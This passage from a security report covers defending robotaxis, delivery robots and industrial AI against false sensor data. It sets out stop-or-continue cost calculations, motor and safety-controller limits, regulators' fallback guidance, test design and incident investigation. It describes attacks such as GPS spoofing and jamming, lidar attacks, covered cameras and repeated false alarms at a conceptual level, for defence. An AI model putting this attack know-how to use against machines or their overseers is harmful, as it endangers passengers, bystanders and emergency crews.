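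SFist asks whether a car should try to escape even if it might hit the attacker or a bystander. Letting the model decide would be dangerous, because it could mistake an excited crowd for a threat. An attacker who could feed the car false data might also provoke an escape. A safer option is to let a remote worker check the cameras and reverse the car slowly if the way is clear. This wouldn't help a surrounded car, but the passengers could at least have a horn and a direct line to the police.

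Some passengers prefer the current rule. A man whose Waymo was surrounded by five people on electric bikes in Los Angeles told Griffith that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked. Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence". That may well be true, since its cars made 15 million trips in 2025, but Griffith gives no count of attacks on occupied cars.

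### An ambulance in Austin

Stopping can endanger people outside the car too. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stood sideways across a street in Austin, Texas, in the path of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. A police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Nobody had attacked the car. Waymo said the car had started a U-turn because the road was blocked, and "briefly yielded" when the ambulance appeared (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*).

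The head of the local ambulance service said that crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. More than 20 units responded, so the 57 seconds is the first unit's arrival time and doesn't measure how long the blocked ambulance waited. A policy analyst at Consumer Reports told Land Line that a similar failure could cost lives (*Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, 2026).

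San Francisco has had similar problems to Austin. KQED reported that the city's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months of 2023 in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. In a letter quoted by Barmann, the mayor wrote that robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and blocked important streets after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews publicly documented incidents and concludes that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but can obstruct traffic and emergency crews.

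Regulators have started to treat this as a safety problem. Texas introduced rules in 2026 that require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July the US road safety regulator said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and told manufacturers to fix it (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026).

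### When to stop

A designer can compare the average cost of stopping with the average cost of carrying on. Let *p* be the chance that a reading is false, *S* the cost of stopping and *H* the harm from proceeding on false data. Stopping costs *S* whether or not the reading is false. Proceeding costs *p* × *H* on average, if proceeding on a true reading costs nothing. The system should therefore stop when

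*p* > *S*/*H*.

If stopping costs $200 and proceeding on false data costs $100,000, stopping costs less on average when the chance of false data is above 200/100,000, or 0.2%. In the earlier camera example, about 6% of alarms were real. That is 30 times the threshold, so with these costs a machine should stop even though most of its alarms are false.

The threshold depends on where the robot is. If stopping halfway across a road would cost an average of $10,000 because a car might hit the robot, the threshold rises to 10%. Below that threshold, the robot should finish crossing before it stops.

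An attacker can change the calculation by provoking false alarms. Suppose a fleet normally has 10 alarms a day and 1% of them involve dangerously false data. An attacker then provokes another 90 alarms a day that involve no dangerous data. The dangerous share falls to 0.1%, which is below the threshold, so under the rule, the system now carries on.

The table compares the daily cost of three policies, assuming slowing down costs $5 and reduces the harm from false data to $2,000.

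| Response to every alarm | 10 alarms a day | 100 alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Stop | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Slow down | $250 | $700 |

With 100 alarms, stopping costs twice as much as ignoring them. But the estimated cost of ignoring them is too low, because it doesn't account for attackers taking advantage of the new policy. An attacker who learns that the fleet ignores alarms can start sending dangerous false readings, and the 0.1% share calculated from past alarms will no longer apply.

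Slowing down is the cheapest response in both columns. On these figures, an attacker could make carrying on cheaper than stopping by pushing the total above 50 alarms a day, but would have to push it above 1,960 to make carrying on cheaper than slowing down. Slowing down also reduces the damage each provoked alarm does. A designer whose only options are stopping and carrying on should therefore look for a third before adjusting the threshold.

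Making stops cheaper also helps. Someone can put a cone on a car in seconds, but an employee may need half an hour to reach it. If a remote worker could safely restart most cars and cut the average cost of a stop from $200 to $20, stopping at all 100 alarms would cost $2,000 a day. The company should also look for repeated stops at one place or involving one person, and reroute its vehicles.

Disabling emergency stops altogether to prevent false ones would be a mistake, because the vehicle would be more exposed to attacks that hide obstacles. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes a lidar attack that made a tactical vehicle perform an emergency stop, which looked just like an ordinary fault. The same type of attack could also hide an obstacle and make the vehicle hit it.

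### Limits between the model and the motors

Some protections work without detecting that a reading is false. They restrict what the model's answer can make the machine do.

A speed limit is the simplest safeguard. The motor controller reduces any command above the limit, whatever caused the model to send it. The energy of a collision depends on the square of the speed, so the 15 kg prototype described earlier carries 67.5 joules at 3 metres per second but only 7.5 joules at 1 metre per second. Limiting motor current also limits force, because an electric motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current. This can keep a closing lid from crushing someone's fingers.

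The limit can also depend on how much clear space the robot has. If the robot takes *t* seconds to react and brakes at a rate *a*, it should keep its speed, *v*, low enough that

*v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking of 2 metres per second squared and 1 metre of clear space, the highest safe speed is about 1.6 metres per second, slightly below the robot's usual 4 mph. This only works if *d* is right. A fixed limit is cruder, but an attacker can't raise it by falsifying a sensor.

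A safety controller is a separate small computer that can slow or stop the machine but can't start it. It should have its own sensor, such as a bumper switch, and should not accept software updates from the computer that runs the model. This separation matters because, in the industrial attacks described earlier, intruders who could reprogram the plants' controllers also disabled alarm and shutdown logic. Someone who wants to halt the machine could also target the safety controller, so it should accept a remote stop command only from an authorised sender. A stop button on the machine itself has to work for everyone, even someone who presses it as a prank.

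For actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a chemical or handing over a parcel, a person can approve the model's request. The server still has to check that the requester is entitled to make it. The approver needs evidence that didn't come through the model's input path. At Natanz, operators looking at replayed pressure readings would have approved whatever those readings seemed to justify. People who approve hundreds of routine requests a day are likely to stop reading them, so designers should save human approval for the few actions that need it.

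These limits do not correct wrong decisions, so a robot with a false position can still travel to the wrong house at a safe speed.

### Government guidance for industrial AI

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies advises operators of power stations, water works and other industrial plants to set performance and safety thresholds below which a plant returns to non-AI systems, either conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to add the new ways AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system.

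The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They warn that when AI directly influences a process, a problem can get worse before operators notice it. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because the models can produce plausible but false information.

The outward-only data flow that the agencies prefer, described earlier, also makes fallback easier. If an AI system only gives advice, operators can switch it off without interrupting the process.

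Manual control is a useful fallback only if people still know how to operate the system by hand. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. It also warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime, and tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

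Returning to conventional control helps when the AI model is at fault, but it does not correct a false sensor reading. If a furnace is at 900 °C but its sensor reports 700 °C, a conventional controller will add heat just as an AI model would. In that case, the plant also needs a different source of data. The guidance mentions alternative sensors, but mainly as a way to check the AI's output.

The guidance is voluntary, and it offers principles but leaves each operator to choose its own thresholds. Its example of an AI system that predicts generator failures is fictional, and the 25% reduction in downtime is a target. The advice is sensible, but the guidance includes no measurements showing that plants that follow it have fewer accidents or recover faster from attacks.

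### Fallbacks for the delivery robot

The robot needs a different response for each kind of doubt.

| What is in doubt | First response | If the doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's view | Stop, unless on a crossing | An employee arranges collection |
| The satellite position | Slow down and use wheels and landmarks | Wait at the edge of the pavement after 50 metres without a landmark |
| The cargo temperature | Continue the delivery | Warn the customer and refund the order if necessary |
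| The robot's identity | Refuse to open the lid | Revoke the credential and send someone to find the robot |
| The connection to the model | Finish any crossing, then stop | Wait for the connection or an employee |

The hardest case is a camera that gets covered while the robot is crossing a road, because the robot might hit someone if it continues and a car might hit the robot if it stops. Checking the camera just before each crossing makes this less likely. At 4 mph, the robot crosses an 8-metre road in about 4.5 seconds, which leaves an attacker little time to cover the lens. If the lens is covered anyway, the robot could flash its lights and creep to the nearer kerb, relying on its wheel sensors and a bumper switch.

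The designers also have to decide when the robot may start again. If it moves as soon as an alarm clears, it could set off during a brief gap in an attack and then act on bad data. Requiring ten seconds of good readings reduces that risk, but then someone can keep the robot stopped by triggering an alarm every nine seconds. After the third interruption, the robot should send an employee a request to look through its camera, and it should keep the lid locked while it waits.

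## Testing the defences and investigating incidents

The delivery robot now has checks on its camera, position, cargo temperature and credentials, and a fallback for each. Its designers still have to test whether these work against an attack. When something goes wrong in service, the company needs enough evidence to tell an attack from a fault.

### Five kinds of test

The cheapest and safest tests come first, so that designers find simple mistakes before they put a moving robot near people.

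| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | Whether a check detects a change in real data | How the robot's response would have changed what happened next |
| Simulation | How the robot behaves in situations too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors react like the simulated ones |
| Bench test with real sensors | What an attack does to the actual electronics | How the robot copes on a street |
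| Closed site | Whether a moving robot slows or stops in time | How often ordinary streets cause false alarms |
| Monitored operation | How often alarms occur in normal work | How well the robot detects attacks that rarely happen |

An engineer can test the wheel check with a recording by adding a growing error to the satellite positions from an ordinary delivery and running the software on the result. One recording can supply hundreds of trials, but the recorded data doesn't change with the robot's actions. Even if the robot would have slowed at the first alarm, the camera footage still shows it moving at full speed. The trial also doesn't test the receiver's own checks, because changing only the coordinates leaves the recorded signal power and clock error unchanged.

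In simulation, a robot can respond to an attack, and engineers can safely test situations such as a child on a crossing. The results depend on how well the engineers have modelled the sensors and the attack. Lu and colleagues' robot arm did much worse than its simulated versions, which shows the risk of relying on simulation alone.

On the bench, testers can attack the sensors physically, for example by putting tape on the lens or an ice pack against the temperature probe. But the robot isn't moving, so even a slow drift in its satellite position doesn't match its wheel readings, and a check that compares the two will work better than it would on a street. Running the wheels on motorised rollers makes the test fairer.

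Tests on a closed site add weather, bumps and braking distances. In monitored operation, a new check can at first record its alarms without acting on them, while the machine still relies on its existing safeguards. Staff can also cover a working robot's camera, under supervision, to see whether the alert reaches someone who acts on it. If a test exposes a fault, the corrected software should go through the earlier tests again, because a fix for one attack may cause false alarms elsewhere.

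### Limits on radio testing

Owning a closed site doesn't give a company the right to jam or spoof satellite signals there. Those signals are so weak that even a small transmitter can disrupt receivers beyond the fence, including those in aircraft. The FCC, which regulates radio in the United States, warns that federal law prohibits operating GPS jammers, even inside a business, classroom, home or vehicle. Offenders risk fines, seizure of the equipment and prison. In the UK, using a jammer operationally is generally an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and a defence body oversees the authorisation of GPS jamming exercises, according to Ofcom's *GPS jamming exercises*.

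Engineers can avoid the problem by containing the signal. In a cabled test, a signal generator feeds false signals directly into the receiver's antenna socket, so almost nothing escapes into the air. Because this bypasses the antennas, it is a poor way to test defences that check where signals come from. In a shielded test, the robot keeps its antennas and sits inside a metal enclosure or an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves.

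US rules require no experimental licence for a device that operates "fully contained within an anechoic chamber or a Faraday cage", according to eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service*. A Faraday cage is an enclosure that blocks radio waves. The exemption doesn't lift the separate US ban on importing and selling jammers, so a laboratory still can't simply order one online.

The US rules became clearer in July 2026, but only for tests against drones. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026) explains how a company with an experimental authorisation may jam the control link of a drone it operates. The test must serve government use and not disrupt anyone else's radio. A footnote excludes equipment for jamming satellite navigation from the ruling. A companion ruling, the FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations*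 (2026), confirms that the ban on deliberate interference doesn't bind the federal government. Companies and state and local authorities must comply unless they qualify for an exemption by acting for the federal government or under its oversight.

A few outdoor events have permission to transmit interference. Every September, Norwegian government agencies spend a week transmitting jamming, spoofed and rebroadcast signals on the island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers, explains that laboratories can be too clean or too cramped for some tests, such as those of a moving car or a helicopter. Participants receive an official log of the transmissions, so they can match each failure to the signal that caused it. They can return the next year to test a fix against the same interference. Companies have to apply months ahead, and the deadline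 for the September 2026 event was 6 April, according to GPS World's *Jammertest 2026 seeks applications for GNSS resilience demonstrations*.

The organisers want "survived Jammertest" to become a selling point. In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, the head of the event says the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point during the campaign, so a buyer should ask which signals the product survived. The buyer has to get the results from the manufacturer, because the organisers don't collect information about participants' weaknesses.

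### What to measure

A single success rate leaves out most of what a defender needs to know. The figures below are invented results for the delivery robot.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Attacks that raise an alarm, divided by all attacks tried | 97 of 100, or 97% |
| False alarms per operating hour | Alarms without an attack, divided by hours of normal operation | 3 in 600 hours, or 0.005 an hour |
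| Time to alarm | Time from the start of the attack to the alarm | 6 seconds |
| Distance or actions before the alarm | How far the robot moves, or what it does, in that time | 11 metres and no lid openings |
| Time to recover | Time from the end of the attack to normal operation | 90 seconds |

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate must be measured at the same settings. A check that always raises an alarm detects every attack, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Even 0.005 false alarms per robot per hour adds up to 70 a day across 1,000 robots that each run for 14 hours a day.

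An average alarm time can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose the robot raises an alarm after 2 seconds in nine trials and after 60 seconds in the tenth. The average is 7.8 seconds, in which a robot moving at 4 mph travels about 14 metres, but in the slowest trial it travels 107 metres. Testers should report the slowest alarms as well as the average.

Testers should also record what the robot did before each alarm. An alarm that comes three seconds after the lid opens counts as a detection but doesn't protect the groceries. Recovery time matters because an attacker can repeat the attack.

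### How many trials are enough

Suppose a check misses a fraction *p* of attacks. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
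| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 100 trials raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%. The same approximation works for false alarms, as in the earlier camera example.

The trials have to be independent. An engineer who alters 10 recordings in 10 ways each has 100 trials, but the results may depend mostly on the recording. In the extreme case, all 10 versions of a recording always give the same result, so the engineer has only 10 independent trials and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

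The limit also applies only to the attack the testers tried. A camera check that catches black tape 300 times in a row may still miss mud or a protester's sign.

### An attacker who adapts

The arithmetic holds only if future attacks and the trials are like random draws from the same collection. But an attacker can look for the attack that the check handles worst.

The wheel check described earlier never catches a satellite position that drifts by less than 0.015 metres per second. Suppose it catches every faster drift, and testers choose drift speeds at random between 0 and 1.5 metres per second. Each trial has a 1% chance of falling below the limit, so the chance of seeing no misses in 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they see none, the testers could correctly report that the miss rate for randomly chosen speeds is probably below 3%. But an attacker who knows how the check works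 will choose a slow drift every time and never trigger it.

Running more random trials doesn't solve this. The company should give its testers the design of the defence and time to look for a way past it. They can then report the greatest harm they could cause without triggering an alarm. Shen and colleagues did this for their lane check when they calculated how far an attacker could push a car sideways unnoticed.

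A test that finds no successful attack is limited evidence that the defence works, because another attacker may be more skilled or more patient. The test report should include what the testers knew about the system, how long they spent and which attacks they tried. If the company then changes the defence, the testers need another chance to adapt their attacks to it.

### Judging a test report

An assessor who wasn't present at the tests should ask for:

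- the exact hardware and software versions, and any changes since the test
- the results of every trial, including any that the testers discarded and why
- the testers' knowledge of the defence
- the hours, places and weather behind the false-alarm rate
- logs of what the robot did, as well as what its detector reported.

Some weaknesses are easy to spot even in a short summary.

| Sign of a weak test | Problem |
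|---|---|
| One sensor alone | The false reading may have no effect on the whole robot |
| A stationary target | Aiming is easier for the attacker, and comparing sensors is easier for the defender |
| No sensor fusion | Other sensors might correct the error, or the false reading might dominate them |
| No reported false alarms | The detector may be too sensitive to use |
| Only altered data | The real signal may not produce the reading that the testers inserted |

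A test that ends at the sensor can make a defence look better or worse than it is, because it doesn't show what later software does with a false reading. That software can suppress the reading or, as in the lidar example from Zhang and colleagues, amplify it.

### Telling an attack from a fault

If a working robot suddenly reports a position 400 metres away, the cause could be an attacker, a broken antenna, a software update or someone else's authorised radio test. Investigators can start by checking whether the problem follows the robot or stays in one place. A broken antenna travels with the robot, while interference usually affects every receiver in an area and ends when the robot leaves. However, a jammer hidden in the cargo box would also travel with the robot.

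In an alert in Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert*, the US Coast Guard asks crews to note the location, time and length of a disruption. Investigators can use these details to look for other ships with the same problem, but they need more to work out the cause.

| Log | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Strength of each satellite signal, total power and clock error | Whether someone was transmitting nearby or the antenna failed |
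| Readings before and after fusion, with their residuals | Which sensor went wrong first |
| Logins, credentials and network addresses | Whether the messages came from the real robot |
| Software versions and changes to settings | Whether an update caused the problem |
| Commands and measured movements | Whether the robot did what the model asked |
| Maintenance, drills and published radio tests | Whether authorised work explains the event |

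A failed antenna and a jammer both make satellite signals harder to detect, but only the jammer raises the total power at the receiver.

The robot should timestamp these records using both its own clock and satellite time. It should also send copies to a server where it can add records but not erase them, since an intruder may try to delete the evidence.

Numeric data takes little space. Fifty values a second at 8 bytes each come to about 35 MB a day, so the company can keep them for weeks and trace a slow drift back to its start. Video at 2 megabits a second takes about 22 GB a day and records passers-by. Keeping only the minute before and after each alarm reduces both the storage needed and the footage of passers-by.

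### Los Angeles and Long Beach, 29 January 2026

On the night of 29 January 2026, ships approaching the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach reported losing GPS. The minutes of the LA/LB Harbor Safety Committee (2026) describe six ships that had checked in with the local traffic service and a seventh 40 miles away. Some lost GPS completely and others lost one of two units. The outages lasted from a few minutes to almost an hour. The traffic service contacted every ship at anchor, and none had noticed a problem.

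In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) show tracking data in which a container ship's position jumped so far that its reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and they describe such jumps as consistent with spoofing. Within the same hour, aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands reported similar trouble and fixed reference stations recorded unusual signal levels, so a fault on one ship can't explain all the affected receivers.

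Six days later, the Coast Guard told the committee that a GPS test was the likely cause and that it was still investigating. The Coast Guard navigation centre's *2026 GPS TESTING SCHEDUEL* (USCG NAVCEN, 2026) lists a test near Santa Catalina Island from 27 January to 2 February. The schedule gives a range of 295 nautical miles for receivers 50 feet above the sea, and both ports are well within it. Haley and Goward also consider this test the most likely source, though not a certain one.

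The schedule is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it covers seven days and a circle almost 1,100 km across. An attack near Los Angeles that week would also have matched it. A log of when the test equipment was transmitting, like the one Jammertest participants receive, would be much more convincing if it matched the ships' reports minute by minute. Neither the meeting minutes nor Haley and Goward's article includes such a log.

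The jumps don't prove that anyone transmitted false positions either, because jamming can produce a track that looks like spoofing. A receiver that is losing its satellites may calculate wildly wrong positions from the few noisy measurements it has left. A crew is also unlikely to believe for long that their ship is travelling at 100 knots.

In April, the LA/LB Harbor Safety Committee heard that a two-week test in March had caused no reported interruptions. An investigator therefore can't assume that every announced test disrupts ships. The January test may still have done so, because it may have used different signals or power.

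Deliberate interference also occurs at these ports. RNT Foundation's *LA / Long Beach Port GPS Jamming Story* (2026) mentions several deliberate cases and one accidental one. Goward is president of the foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation, and Haley is a consultant for UHU, the company whose detection work the foundation praises. Goward and Haley therefore have an interest in drawing attention to interference, but they accept the less alarming explanation for the January case. The test is the best explanation on the public evidence, and the Coast Guard's "likely" is about right.

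### Legal duties and standards

Few rules require evidence about attacks on sensors. Most deal with networks, software and access.

| Rule or standard | Scope | Date | Evidence about sensor attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | Current version in force since 10 January 2025 | Risk assessment and testing, but no set sensor test |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Connected products sold in the EU | Since 11 September 2026 | None in advance, only reports after certain events |
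| Cyber Resilience Act: full product rules | The same products | From December 2027 | No set sensor test |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems, where a law or contract requires it | System requirements from 2013, component requirements from 2019 | No set sensor test |

**Vehicles.** UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) comes closest to requiring such evidence. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and some smaller vehicles that have at least one electronic control unit, but normally not pavement robots. Before approval, a manufacturer must assess a long list of threats and test its protections. The list includes false GNSS messages, interference with sensors, the use of a magnet to change a gearbox sensor's readings, falsified temperatures for sensitive goods, and the remote unlocking of cargo doors.

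The authority or its technical service must also test a sample of the vehicle's protections, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rates as high. If a manufacturer rates lidar spoofing as a low risk, the authority may never test the protection against it. The regulation does not specify a number of trials, a maximum miss rate or a standard attack.

Some of the protections the regulation lists don't suit the threat. It calls for security controls on systems with remote access to counter interference with sensors, but those controls wouldn't stop a laser. It also requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of GNSS messages, but a genuine message that an attacker rebroadcasts would pass that check. Manufacturers must add other protections if the listed ones aren't enough, so the vehicle's security depends heavily on how critically the authority reads the risk assessment.

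At a UN meeting in January 2023, an expert from the engineering body SAE International argued against including the GNSS entry before authentication was widely available in production vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The 2025 text still includes it. In April 2026 the UK proposed changes to the tables of threats and protections, including those on spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026).

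The regulation also requires vehicles to log data that investigators can use to analyse attempted and successful attacks. Manufacturers must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their protections still work.

**Connected products.** European reporting deadlines are much shorter. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available. For an incident, it is due within a month. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says the duty applies to manufacturers and, in some cases, to organisations that support open-source software. If the delivery company buys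 its robots, their manufacturer has to report.

The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and a customer's complaint or a news report can be enough to make it aware. The duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. If a complaint makes the robot's maker aware of an attack at 9:00 on a Friday, the early warning is due by 9:00 on Saturday. The Los Angeles case shows that finding a cause can take much longer, so a manufacturer may have to report while it is still investigating.

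It is less clear which sensor attacks count as actively exploited vulnerabilities or severe incidents. TechTarget describes the former as security flaws that attackers have used in the real world, and says the latter include compromised sensitive data and malicious code. An attacker who used a flaw like Shark's to control other people's vacuums would be a clear case. Tape over a lens probably isn't one, because it doesn't exploit a flaw in the product's security. A spoofed receiver falls somewhere between the two, and manufacturers should decide how to treat spoofing before an incident leaves them only 24 hours to decide.

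The rest of the Act's product rules apply from December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* from Ireland's NCSC. They cover the integrity of data and the availability of essential functions, which false readings and jamming can undermine, but they don't prescribe a sensor test.

**Industrial plants.** IEC 62443 is the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems. It covers logins, permissions, protected communication, logging and checks on incoming data. It also requires equipment to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. A check on incoming data can reject a temperature of 4,000 °C, but it may accept a false reading of 4 °C because that value is ordinary. Neither IEC 62443 nor the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners sets a sensor test.

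A buyer who wants evidence about sensor attacks should require it in the contract and specify the attacks to be tested, the number of trials and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.
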